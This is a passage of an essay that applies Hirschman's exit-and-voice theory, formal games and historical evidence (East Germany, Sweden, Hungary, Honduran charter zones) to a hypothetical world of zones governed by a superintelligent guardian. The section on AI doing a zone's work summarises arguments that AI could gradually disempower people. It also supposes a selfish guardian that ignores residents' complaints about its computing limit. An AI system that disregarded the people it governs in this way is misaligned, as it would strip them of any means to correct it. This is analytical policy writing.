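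They compared the process to simulated annealing, a method that computers use to search for the best of many possible arrangements. A walker in fog who is trying to find the lowest point in hilly country will soon get stuck in a small hollow if he only steps downhill. The method makes him take some uphill steps, many at the start and fewer over time. An unstable voting system has a similar effect in a mixed zone, because policies keep changing and each change leads some people who had settled for a poor fit to move. As like-minded people gather, policies change less and people stay.

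These citizens are artificial, so the result shows only what could happen. If it holds for real people, a say over local rules and the freedom to move between zones can work together, and a zone can tolerate a fairly turbulent democracy because people who lose a vote can leave. But the framework is a single jurisdiction that includes everyone, and the turbulent systems did worse in that setting. So a voting system that works well in the zones might be a poor way to give people a say over the framework.

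### Do people sort in practice?

Rhode and Strumpf tested the theory against about 140 years of American history. They reasoned that if people choose where to live mainly by local taxes and services, communities should grow more different from one another as moving gets cheaper. Moving did get much cheaper. After inflation, travelling a mile by rail in 1995 cost about a third of what it had in 1895, and a phone call home from across the country cost less than 1 percent of its 1915 price. People also moved often enough to sort themselves this way. Rhode and Strumpf calculated that if two equal groups started out evenly mixed across two regions, and 4 percent of the population moved each year to join their own group, the groups would be completely separate in twelve and a half years.

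But communities became more alike. Rhode and Strumpf measured how much local spending varied by dividing the standard deviation by the average. For education spending per person, this ratio fell from 0.66 across counties in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. Counties also became more alike in how they voted for president. An index that is 0 when every county has the same mix of voters and 1 when supporters of different candidates live in entirely separate counties fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. In the 92 municipalities of the Boston area, the one clear increase in separation was between black and white residents of the city and its suburbs, and Rhode and Strumpf thought racial discrimination was a more likely cause than local services.

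In surveys, too, only 5 percent of American households that had moved in the previous year gave public services, including schools, as their main reason, while about half named either work or family and friends. Rhode and Strumpf concluded that local services do influence where people live, but that other forces have overwhelmed their influence in the long run. They considered the growth of the federal government as a possible explanation, since it leaves communities less to differ about. They argued that it could slow the sorting but could not by itself make people who had already sorted themselves mix again.

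A world of zones would favour sorting more than America does. An income that followed people everywhere would remove most of the need to move for work, and zones could differ far more than two towns under the same national laws. Family and friends would still keep people where they were, or draw them to zones whose rules they did not much like.

There is good evidence that people respond to local conditions over shorter distances. In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) tested whether people avoided factories that released toxic chemicals into the air. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and compared how their populations changed between 1990 and 2000. Circles that had such pollution at the start ended the decade with 10 to 16 percent fewer people than they would otherwise have had. Where the pollution arrived during the decade,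 the loss was 5 to 9 percent, and where it ended, the population rose by 5 to 7 percent.

These figures give an almost empty circle the same weight as a crowded one. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the effect of existing pollution shrank to between 3 and 5 percent, and the gain after it ended shrank to about 3 percent. The effect of new pollution was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Factories might also close because a district is in decline, which would confuse cause and effect, so Banzhaf and Walsh compared circles within the same school district or postal code, where people have much the same choice of jobs. The main pattern remained.

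This fits with the longer history, because a family can move half a mile to get away from fumes without changing jobs or losing touch with anyone, and many such moves need not make whole towns or counties more distinct. The study's emissions data also depend on a rule that nobody could avoid by moving. The national government requires factories that handle large amounts of certain chemicals to report what they release, and that requirement was the same in all 25,166 circles. Some residents may have wanted it stricter and some factory owners may have wanted it gone, but moving from one circle to another could not have shown either preference.

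## Does the chance that people leave restrain a ruler who does not need them?

Moving can help the person who moves even if no ruler changes a rule in response. It can also help the people who stay, if rulers improve their rules to stop others from leaving. But rulers do this only when the leavers would take something the rulers want to keep, such as taxes, work or political support. If a zone has 1,000 residents who each pay 10 in tax, and 200 of them leave over a new rule, its rulers have 2,000 less to spend and must decide whether the rule is worth the lost revenue. The managers of Nigeria's railway could avoid that decision because public money covered what they lost when customers switched to trucks.

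### A game of leaving, complaining and staying

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's theory into a game that shows when a ruler will give way. Before the game begins, the government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, such as money or a civil right. She can leave, complain, or carry on, which Clark and colleagues call loyalty, though it implies no affection. Complaining reduces her payoff by *c*. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, in which case she then chooses whether to leave or stay.

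*E* is what leaving is worth to her, on a scale where staying without the benefit is worth 0. *L* is what the government gains from keeping her.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
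| She complains, the government ignores her, and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

We solve such a game by starting with the last move. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave if *E* is above 0. The government can foresee this, so it gives way if the *L* it would then have is greater than the 1 it would have after she left. If *E* is 0 or less, she will stay whatever the government does, so it does better by ignoring her, since 1 + *L* is always more than *L*.

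Suppose leaving is worth 0.4 to her and complaining lowers her payoff by 0.2. If her staying is worth 3 to the government, she complains, gets the benefit back and ends up with 0.8. If her staying is worth only 0.5, the government would ignore her, so she leaves without complaining. If leaving would make her worse off, she gets nothing, even if her staying is worth 3 to the government.

A citizen can make the government yield only if leaving is better for her than putting up with the loss, and the government values her staying more than what it took from her. According to Clark and colleagues, East Germany's rulers knew by 1961 that they relied on their citizens to keep the economy going. They built the Berlin Wall so that citizens could no longer leave, and could then ignore them despite needing them as much as before.

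In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If it needs a citizen who can leave, the government doesn't take the benefit from her, so she has no reason to complain. The residents of a zone where nobody complains may therefore be either very powerful or powerless.

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, had already built a game in which citizens can organise and bargain. They and their leader divide 1 unit between them. If the citizens leave, they get *q*_C and the leader gets *q*_L, which together come to less than 1, so both sides can gain from a deal. Citizens who have not organised get an offer worth exactly what they would get by leaving, *q*_C. If they pay the cost of organising, they split the gains from a deal equally with the leader and receive

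(1 + *q*_C − *q*_L) / 2.

If leaving is worth 0.3 to the citizens and would reduce the leader to 0.1, they get 0.3 if they don't organise and 0.6 if they do. If the leader would still have 0.5 after they left, organising gets them only 0.4. At 0.7, the leader loses nothing when they leave, and they gain nothing by organising. Gehlbach thought this helped explain why Russian workers in the 1990s often accepted long delays in their wages without striking. The delays were worst at firms that dominated the local job market and would lose little if workers left.

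The two games give different results for people who have nowhere good to go. In Clark and colleagues' game, they get nothing. In Gehlbach's, citizens for whom leaving is worth 0 can still get 0.45 by bargaining if their departure would reduce the leader's payoff to 0.1. But in both games, they have no leverage over a leader who loses nothing when they leave.

### When AI does a zone's work

Free movement helps with only one of the two conditions. The guardian can make it easy for residents to leave, but that doesn't make a zone's human rulers want to keep them.

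Suppose the council of Ines's zone takes her workshop for a park and pays her nothing. If the council depends on taxes from engineers like Ines, it may need her enough to return the workshop when she threatens to leave. If it owns machines that do the engineering, it can let her go and keep the workshop. She still has somewhere else to live, which matters a lot, but the council has no reason to treat the next resident differently. Her departure also does nothing to help a neighbour who can't bear to leave his parents.

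Until AI can do everything, some residents will be useful to rulers, who may look after only them. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments responded to industries that used sophisticated technology and skilled people, who could credibly threaten to leave, but preyed on the general population.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same thing could happen to almost everyone as AI replaces people, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. They say that people keep states responsive deliberately, through votes and protests, but also because states need them to work, pay taxes and fight. That need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. If AI takes over these jobs, a state could keep its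 elections and still have much less reason to care about the voters.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about economic classes. European elites gave up some of their wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes would have stopped production. Once AI and robots did the producing, he argues, elites would have no material reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. An owner of robots could do without a steward, a clerk or a blacksmith. Even a feudal lord needed such people and lived among them, which gave him obligations to those below him.

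Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and both works give reasons to expect a change that cannot yet be observed. Rulers also have motives other than need. Today's states support many people who are too old or ill to work, although many of those people can vote. The guardian would also block the worst of what Carvalho fears by preventing a zone from attacking its residents or locking them in, but the zone's ruler could still stop caring whether they stayed.

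### Rulers who live on oil

Oil states provide a partial test, because a government that sells oil needs less money from its people. It still needs them as soldiers and officials, so it depends on them more than a ruler with capable AI would.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals showed the same pattern, but other commodity exports did not. One explanation he tested was that oil governments can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduces pressure for democracy. Another was that they can afford stronger security forces. The second makes the evidence harder to interpret, because oil makes a ruler more powerful as well as less dependent on the people.

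Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in other ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

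Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s but a strong negative one from about 1980. Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they averaged over two centuries, although only four countries produced much oil as late as 1949. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil democratised much more. Between 1940 and 1980 the two groups became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980 states without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 worth per person a year.

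Many of these countries had oil before the 1970s, but foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Oil began to protect authoritarian rulers at about the time they got this money, as we would expect if needing taxpayers restrains a ruler. Andersen and Ross think this is the reason but say that they can't prove it.

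The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they average over dictatorships and established democracies, and oil seems to keep the dictatorships in place without harming the democracies.

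Norway, Canada and Britain stayed democratic after the oil money came, and Clark and colleagues point out that they already had strong democratic institutions. A zone whose residents can already vote out its council may likewise keep a responsive government after AI takes over the work. In Clark and colleagues' game, *L* includes a citizen's support, so an elected council may still need people whose labour it can replace. It would mind less if its opponents left, since they would take their votes with them.

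The guardian could also give zone rulers a reason to want residents. If it paid everyone an income that they kept when they moved, and let zones tax that income, a zone would lose revenue whenever someone left. A ruler who gained 1 from a bad rule but lost 2 in tax for each person it drove out would have reason to reconsider the rule. Clark and colleagues' account of foreign aid suggests one limit to this incentive. Dictators who depend on donors tend to make the smallest reforms that keep the money coming. Zone rulers who depended on taxing residents might likewise do just enough to keep them.

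### The guardian loses nobody

No higher authority makes the guardian need people in the same way. But suppose it does need them, perhaps to maintain its machines, and is as selfish as the government in the game. The computing limit takes something worth 1 from Ines and gives it to the guardian. If she moves to another zone, she is still under the framework, so the guardian loses none of the value it gets from her.

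This changes two rows of the table. Where the citizen leaves, the ruler's payoff rises from 1 to 1 + *L*. If the guardian ignores Ines's complaint, it gets 1 + *L* whether she then moves or stays. If it gives way, it gets *L*. Ignoring her is therefore better by 1, however much the guardian needs her. Suppose her staying under the framework is worth 1,000 to the guardian (*L* = 1,000). It gets 1,001 by ignoring her and 1,000 by giving way, so it keeps the limit. If she had an outside exit that she preferred to staying, the same guardian would get only 1 by ignoring her and 1,000 by giving way, so it would give way.

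Her move might still cause the guardian some loss, *d*, say because a data centre in her old zone loses a good engineer. That usually gives her no leverage either, because the limit is the same in both zones and so doesn't affect which one she prefers. If she likes the seaside better, she will go there whether or not the guardian relaxes the limit, and the guardian will lose *d* either way. Her threat would work only if the limit itself were driving her out, by making her zone dull for engineers, and if *d* were greater than 1.

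If a hundred thousand people moved to the same small zone in protest, the guardian would have to find them housing. But the move would be a demonstration, and they could cause as much trouble by blocking a road.

Refusing to work would be a stronger threat to a guardian that needed people's labor. Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of support as exit, including working less. Such a guardian would lose *L* if its engineers went on strike, even if none of them moved away. A superintelligence that could do the work itself would lose little, and if it also paid everyone's income, people would depend on it instead. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about states that hand out the wealth AI produces and so gain economic leverage over the people they support.

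People with no exit can sometimes win concessions by bluffing. Clark and colleagues show that a government that needs its citizens but isn't sure which of them would leave may give way to some who would have stayed. Bluffing is unlikely to work against a guardian that knows they have nowhere else to go.

### A guardian that wants to know

This argument applies only if the guardian gains from a bad rule and has to be forced to give it up. In the designs with a guardian, it is assumed to care about people, so it doesn't have to be forced. Suppose it values each unit of Ines's welfare as much as *a* units of its own. Relaxing the limit lowers its welfare by 1 and raises hers by 1, so it relaxes the limit whenever *a* is greater than 1. *L* and *E* no longer affect the decision. If the limit exists to protect other people, the guardian weighs their safety against her loss in the same way.

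Such a guardian could still make mistakes, but it would want to hear about them. Clark and colleagues note that Hirschman treated decline as an accident that a government would want to fix if it knew, whereas in their game the government does the damage on purpose. A manager who cared about the Nigerian railway would have looked into why the peanuts were going by truck, even with the losses fully covered.

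On this view migration is useful because the guardian can learn from it. Moving takes effort and means leaving friends behind, so someone who moves freely and knows both places probably expects a real improvement. People who would never write a petition still move, and they can do so without understanding what is wrong with a zone's government or being able to explain why they are unhappy there. Suppose families with young children start leaving a zone six months after it closes its night clinic. The guardian could ask some of them why, compare the zone with others that kept their clinics, and tell the council what it found. It could do this for thousands of rules at once, and would notice a small problem before anyone organised a protest.

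The guardian could also learn from people who stay. If most of the parents who remain live near a hospital in the next zone, the closure may be worse than it looks from the number of departures. A superintelligence could probably learn far more from such patterns than any government has learned from a census or an election. This is a strong reply for local rules, because the guardian doesn't need to fear losing people to act on what it learns from their moves, and it can help those who never move.

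Now suppose that the computing limit lowers every resident's welfare by 3 units in every zone. Because the loss is the same everywhere, people make the same moves as before. Even a well-meaning guardian would be badly mistaken if it took steady migration as a sign that residents were content.

The guardian could ask residents instead. Gehlbach observes that a leader with no conflict of interest with the members could ask them how things were going, as Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York, liked to do. But then the guardian would be relying on voice. Even a guardian with no interests of its own would face Samuelson's problem again, because residents who disagree about the limit have reason to exaggerate how much it matters to them.

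An experiment might get round this. The guardian could raise the limit tenfold in a few zones and watch who moved there and who left. The limit would then be a local rule during the trial, so people's moves would provide some evidence about it. That evidence would need careful interpretation, because people who moved in for the computers might endanger everyone outside, who could not show their objection by moving. Even a short trial of lifting the ban on building a rival AI could be fatal. For that rule, the guardian would have to rely on its own judgement and what people told it, and people would have to rely on its goodwill to act on what they said.

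## Does easy exit weaken or strengthen the demand for a say?

Easy movement between zones could make residents less willing to tell a guardian what is wrong with its rules, which is a problem if the guardian relies on them for this. People can leave on their own, but complaining well takes practice and usually the company of others. *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hirschman's 1970 warning that the chance to leave can "atrophy the development of the art of voice". It adds that people struggle to start a protest movement if each worries that the others plan to leave.

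The people who leave first may be the ones a protest most needs. Hirschman had seen this among customers of the Nigerian railway, and he had himself been one of many young Jews who left Germany after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes a preface in which Hirschman traced his book to "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened community they left behind. Hirschman thought the guilt made little sense, because by then nobody who stayed could have had an effective voice either. Departures deprive a community of its voice only if the people who leave could have achieved something by staying.

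But the chance to leave could also strengthen voice. As the games of exit and voice showed, a complaint carries more weight when the person making it can leave, at least if the ruler needs her. Being able to leave also makes complaining less risky. A worker who knows she can find another job has less to fear from an employer who sacks people for complaining. And a crowd at the border shows those who stay how many others are unhappy.

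### East Germany

For most of its history East Germany seemed to confirm Hirschman's worry. West Germany gave citizenship to anyone who got across the border, so discontented East Germans tried to leave instead of forming an opposition. Their government helped some of them go, getting rid of people who might cause trouble while keeping those it needed. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications to leave, reports that active opponents of the regime were more likely to get permission. The authorities were also more likely to punish them for applying. Pensioners had a better chance of getting permission than other applicants, while professionals had a worse one.

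This worked only for a while. In late 1983 the government gave in to international pressure and let an additional 65,200 people leave. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) compares changes in crime in counties that lost many people and counties that lost few. In the high-emigration counties, all forms of crime fell at first, but several years later political crimes rose sharply, mainly because more people tried to cross the border illegally. Those who had left gave their relatives a reason to follow, and neighbours had learned that open defiance could win a permit. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants. These people were demanding to leave, but not yet demanding a say in the rules.

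In East Germany in 1989, the demand to leave and the demand for a say came together. Hirschman (1993) reconsidered his theory in light of that year's events in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. People hoping to emigrate gathered outside a church in Leipzig and chanted "We want out". On 4 September one person answered "I'm staying here", and a week later a crowd was chanting "We're staying here", a chant the government had more reason to fear. The two groups were rivals for a time, but they eventually marched together under the slogan "We are the people".

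Dresden went through the same change in five days. People trying to leave the country filled the area around the railway station, and the police cleared it brutally. Riots and demonstrations followed, where people shouted both chants. On 8 October protesters staged a sit-in near the station, and a young priest persuaded a police official to let them appoint representatives. They formed a delegation of twenty to speak for the crowd.

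Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, counted more than 1,500 public protests between September 1989 and the elections of March 1990. In roughly the same period, over 400,000 people left East Germany, nearly 3 percent of the population. He argues that the exodus gave protesters something to rally around in a country where surveillance had made organising hard, but that it was the protesters who brought down the state.

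Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the connection between emigration and protest in a 2003 article comparing East German counties. Protest increased with emigration up to a point and decreased beyond it. They explained that departures show people that others are discontented too, but also break up the groups of friends and colleagues who might have protested together. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of emigration from that of the discontent behind it, since an unhappy county will probably have more emigration and more protest.

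### Sweden and Mexico

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the country's average population over the period, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) studied how this affected politics in the places the emigrants left. Simply comparing municipalities with high and low emigration would mislead, because a harsh landowner might both drive people abroad and crush the local union.

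Karadja and Prawitz looked for a cause of emigration unrelated to local politics. Unusual frosts ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867, and families near Gothenburg or Malmö, the main emigration ports, could leave more cheaply than those far inland. The first emigrants sent home letters and prepaid tickets, so their home areas kept losing people for decades. Karadja and Prawitz therefore used the combination of frost and closeness to a port to predict emigration, while controlling for the separate effect of each. The method works only if that combination affected later politics through emigration alone.

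The working-paper version of *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) reports that emigration had large political effects. Doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to the top tenth. A 10 percent increase in emigration raised turnout in national elections by about 0.8 points and the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points. Municipalities that had lost more people also had higher participation in the 1909 general strike and spent more on welfare.

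Events in the town of Ljusne suggest how this could happen. The main employer there owned every building and forbade its workers to organise. In 1906, after a clash with the local Social Democrats, it sacked the leaders and used the police to threaten others with eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America instead of giving in. National press coverage badly hurt the owner's reputation. One sacked organiser said there were only two places in the world for people like him, Ljusne or America. Unions elsewhere saw the value of having somewhere else to go, and those in Stockholm taught their members English.

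By 1890, Swedish communities with more emigration did not have significantly smaller populations than those with less, partly because fewer of their people had moved elsewhere in Sweden and partly because families had more children. So there were still plenty of people who could join a union.

The statistical result is in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, argued that the original analysis had mismeasured emigration, ignored moves within Sweden and failed to rule out other influences on local politics. With his corrections, he found no link between emigration and politics. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, had already answered an earlier version of his comment. They argued that his own test contradicted his claim about measurement, and that his controls removed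 most of the variation that could have revealed an effect. Until someone settles this, there is better evidence from Ljusne that emigration could help a union than there is from the regressions that it usually did.

In Mexico, by contrast, easy exit seems to have weakened the demand for land reform. Sellars (2016) studied the redistribution of land to peasants, which began while many Mexicans were leaving for the United States. The American stock market crash of 1929 closed off emigration for reasons unrelated to Mexican villages. Before the crash, areas with more emigration received less land reform. After 1930 the pattern reversed. Once people could no longer leave, they had more reason to organise and demand land. But many emigrants also came home in those years, and they may have brought back new skills or grievances.

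Evidence from other countries also mostly suggests that emigration makes the population left behind quieter. *Emigration and Political Contestation* finds that between 1960 and 2010 higher emigration led to fewer protests and strikes at home, but that emigration from autocracies to democracies could increase peaceful protest. In Germany the effect may have lasted generations. More than a million Germans went to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice* links a one-standard-deviation increase in emigration during those years to a Nazi vote share that was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher some eighty years later. It finds no such link for earlier and later waves, when people left mainly for economic reasons. This fits Hirschman's worry if the emigrants of the revolutionary years cared more about politics than those in the other waves, though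 much else happened in those towns over eighty years.

These results do not establish a general law. Emigration seems more likely to help those who stay when there are enough of them to organise, when they could still leave too, and when somebody powerful would mind if they did. It seems more likely to hurt them when the organisers leave.

### The European Union and Hungary

The European Union is the closest real case to a world of zones. Each of its 27 member states has its own laws and government, but EU law binds them all, and most citizens can move to another member state to live and work. A Hungarian who dislikes her government can take a train to Vienna and live under another one the same day.

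In *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* (2020), the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued that free movement within the EU helped Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010, to weaken the country's democracy and stay in power. Discontented citizens could leave, which shrank the opposition, and the money they sent home supported the economy. In Kelemen's account, EU funds and protection from allied parties in the European Parliament also helped Orbán. Karadja and Prawitz cite a related finding by the economists Anelli and Peri that emigration from Italy during the Great Recession slowed political change there.

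One difficulty for Kelemen is that many Hungarians went abroad for better wages, and some of them would have voted for Orbán or not voted at all. Another is that the Hungarians living elsewhere in the EU could not have closed the gap in the 2022 election with their own votes, even if every one had stayed and opposed him. They numbered several hundred thousand, and Orbán's Fidesz party beat the united opposition by about 1.1 million votes. They might have mattered more in 2018, when Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats, exactly the number it needed to change the constitution alone. A teacher or journalist who stays can also influence how other people vote.

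Leaving the country did not have to mean losing a vote either. Hungarian citizens abroad who had no address in Hungary could vote by post. Most of them belonged to Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries, and they overwhelmingly supported Fidesz. Those who had moved away for work but kept a Hungarian address had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate. The loss of voice that Kelemen described therefore resulted partly from election law, which the government controlled.

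In April 2026 Orbán lost a parliamentary election to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, a former member of Orbán's own camp. If free movement had weakened the opposition, it had not done so enough to keep Orbán in office for good. Kelemen's weaker claim, that emigration helped the government last, could still be true, because nobody knows whether Orbán would have lost sooner if the borders had been closed. The election is also a poor test of free movement's effect, because the borders were as open in 2026 as in 2022, when Orbán won. EU money, which Kelemen also counts as a support for the government, had shrunk in the meantime, because the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary.

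The election does show how much depends on what the people who stay can do. Hungarians who had not left could still vote out their government, even under election rules it had written to favor itself. The upper tier also gave them some help. Tisza's first big success came in the 2024 European Parliament election, when it won nearly 30 percent of the Hungarian vote and showed that it could compete with Fidesz.

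The European Parliament is one of the most important differences between the EU and the designs with a guardian. EU citizens elect it directly, and a Hungarian living in Vienna may vote for its members there. She loses some influence over Hungary when she moves, but keeps her say over the common rules. She could also move to a country outside the EU, and a member state can withdraw from the union.

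Britain used both voice and exit over a rule that nobody could avoid by moving within the EU. Many British voters objected to free movement itself, which applied in every member country. In 2014 they made the anti-EU party UKIP the largest British party in the European Parliament. Two years later a majority voted to leave the EU, and Britain left in 2020. Being able to live in 27 other countries had not stopped British voters from caring about the common rules, though those who cared most were often people with no wish to live anywhere else.

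### Speaking up in a world of zones

Apart from the British case, this evidence is about people who could get away from the ruler they opposed. The workers of Ljusne escaped their employer, and the Hungarian in Vienna escapes Orbán's laws. In *Empowerment or Disintegration*, a study of migration within rural China, Lu (2019) notes that earlier research on exit and voice had mostly looked at people who left a political system completely. The evidence applies fairly directly to a zone's local rules. If Ines leaves a zone with a bad council, her old neighbours may lose their best organiser, or the council may start to listen to those who remain. It applies much less to the computing limit, because she cannot escape the limit by moving and the guardian does not lose her when she moves.

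Moving between zones could still affect how people use their voice against the framework, because it changes who lives near whom. Suppose a million people live in a hundred zones of 10,000, and 50,000 of them want a looser computing limit. If they are spread evenly, each zone has 500 of them, and they would lose a vote on the limit in every assembly. If they live together, they fill five zones and can pass resolutions, pay for research into safer computing and send delegates to argue their case. But then nobody in the other ninety-five zones has a neighbour whom the limit hurts, and the objection may come to look like the complaint of a few odd places.

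Which of these happens would depend on what else the opponents have in common. People choose zones for their local rules, so engineers who like the same schools and working hours might end up in the same zone and find that they all resent the computing limit. Parents who resent a limit on family size might meet in religious zones. Opponents of a framework rule that bothers people of every kind would be scattered across zones, even if there were far more of them.

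Contentment with local life could also either strengthen or weaken the demand for a say. Once Ines has moved to a zone with Sunday shopping, she no longer has to spend her evenings arguing about shop hours. She could use the time to argue about the computing limit instead, or she could relax. If she has solved every earlier problem by moving, she may never have run a meeting or learned how to persuade people who disagree with her. When she meets a rule she cannot escape, she will have to learn both. A zone that lets its residents govern themselves would give her practice, which is a reason to care about having a say in local rules even where moving is easy.

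She would also have fewer allies. In the crowds in Leipzig and Dresden, people who wanted to reform the country gained strength from those who only wanted to leave it. The guardian would let most people who wanted to leave do so. Somebody who hated their zone's council would move to another zone instead of joining a protest against the framework, so the people who objected to the framework would have to protest alone.

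Internal exit would give them one advantage that the union members of Ljusne had. Suppose the council of Ines's zone supports the computing limit and threatens to take away her workshop if she keeps campaigning against it. She can move to a zone with a more tolerant council and keep campaigning there. Local rulers could therefore do little to silence critics of the framework, and people might criticise it more openly than if they had to stay. But moving would not protect her if the guardian itself wanted her to stop.

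## What happened in charter cities, seasteads and other places built on exit?

Hungary and East Germany were ordinary states that people wanted to leave. Several groups have tried to build new places where the freedom to leave would be the main check on government and voting would matter little. A charter city is a new city, usually on empty land, whose laws differ from those of the country around it. A seastead is a permanent settlement at sea. Both resemble a zone, and both have had to deal with states that claimed power over them.

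### The case for starting from nothing

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in a 2009 talk. He argued that bad rules keep many people poor, and that these rules are hard to change for a whole country at once because somebody always benefits from them. He suggested that a government could instead set aside an empty site, write a charter for it, and admit anyone who wanted to live there. The new rules would then bind only people who had chosen them. His model was Hong Kong, where British officials governed a city that drew huge numbers of people from mainland China.

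Settlers and investors might not trust a poor country to leave such a city alone, so Romer wanted a richer country to act as guarantor by appointing the administrators and running the courts. In the talk he imagined Canada running a city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. The city's residents might not elect their governor, but Canadian voters could remove the government that had appointed him. Romer's plan therefore kept some effective voice over who ran the city, but gave it to people who lived elsewhere.

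Patri Friedman, a software engineer and the grandson of Milton Friedman, wanted to do without a host country. In 2008 he co-founded the Seasteading Institute with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Friedman thinks government is an industry with too little competition, for two reasons. States have already claimed almost all the land, so anyone who wants to start a new government has to win an election, a revolution or a war. Switching governments is also hard, because people have to leave their homes and jobs. The ocean has room for new governments, and if buildings float, a family can have its house towed to a different community. A government has to keep its taxpayers happy if they can leave that easily. Tiebout had assumed that people had many communities to choose from, and Friedman was trying to create them.

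### Honduras tries twice

Romer found his first interested host in Madagascar, but its president lost power in 2009, partly because of anger over a separate plan to lease farmland to a South Korean company. Honduras was next, and in 2011 its Congress changed the constitution to allow "special development regions" with their own laws. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history written from the opponents' side, counts more than 50 legal challenges to the plan. Romer expected to lead a commission that would oversee the regions. He withdrew in September 2012, after he learned from the press that officials had signed an agreement with private developers without telling the commission. No foreign government had agreed to be the guarantor either.

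In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law that created the regions. Two months later Congress dismissed the four judges of the court's constitutional chamber who had opposed the regions. The immediate dispute was over a police reform law, but Tercera Información treats the dismissals as revenge for the ruling on the regions. In January 2013 Congress passed a similar amendment to create Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials), and eight months later it passed a detailed law. The Supreme Court upheld the new zones in 2014, and investors now rely on that ruling in Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025).

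The American company Honduras Próspera opened the first zone in 2020, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its backers include venture funds led by Thiel and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The zone, also called Próspera, has claimed about 2,000 residents, but most are "e-residents", who can register a business there without living on the island. Anyone who joins signs a contract with the zone, much as Nozick imagined members of his communities would.

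Residents have a limited say in Próspera's local rules. They elect five of the council's nine members, the company appoints the other four, and decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes. Even if all five elected members want to change a rule, they need the vote of at least one company appointee, so the company has a veto. Four elected members voting together can also block a change. Because either side can block changes, the existing rules tend to stay in force, and the company's lawyers drafted the original ones.

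A committee above the council could approve or reject a zone's rules. The Honduran president's government appointed its members, and neither the zone's residents nor the people of Crawfish Rock, the fishing village next door, had a vote on them. The villagers had signed no contract, and they feared that the state would use its powers under the ZEDE law to take their land for the zone, although the company promised never to ask for this.

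### Repeal, and a claim for billions

Honduran citizens did have an effective voice over the law that made the zones possible. In November 2021 they elected Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the ZEDEs, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law. Congress also passed a decree that ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, describes as seeking to remove the zones from the constitution. The constitutional change needed a second vote in a later session, and Congress never completed it.

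The company had prepared for a change of government. According to a filing by Honduras Próspera, its legal stability agreement with Honduras took effect in March 2021, and the two sides amended it on 18 November, ten days before the election. The company says Honduras guaranteed the zone's legal framework for 50 years. In December 2022 it and two related companies authorised a claim against Honduras. Reuters (2024) put the claim at close to $10.8 billion, about a third of the country's annual GDP.

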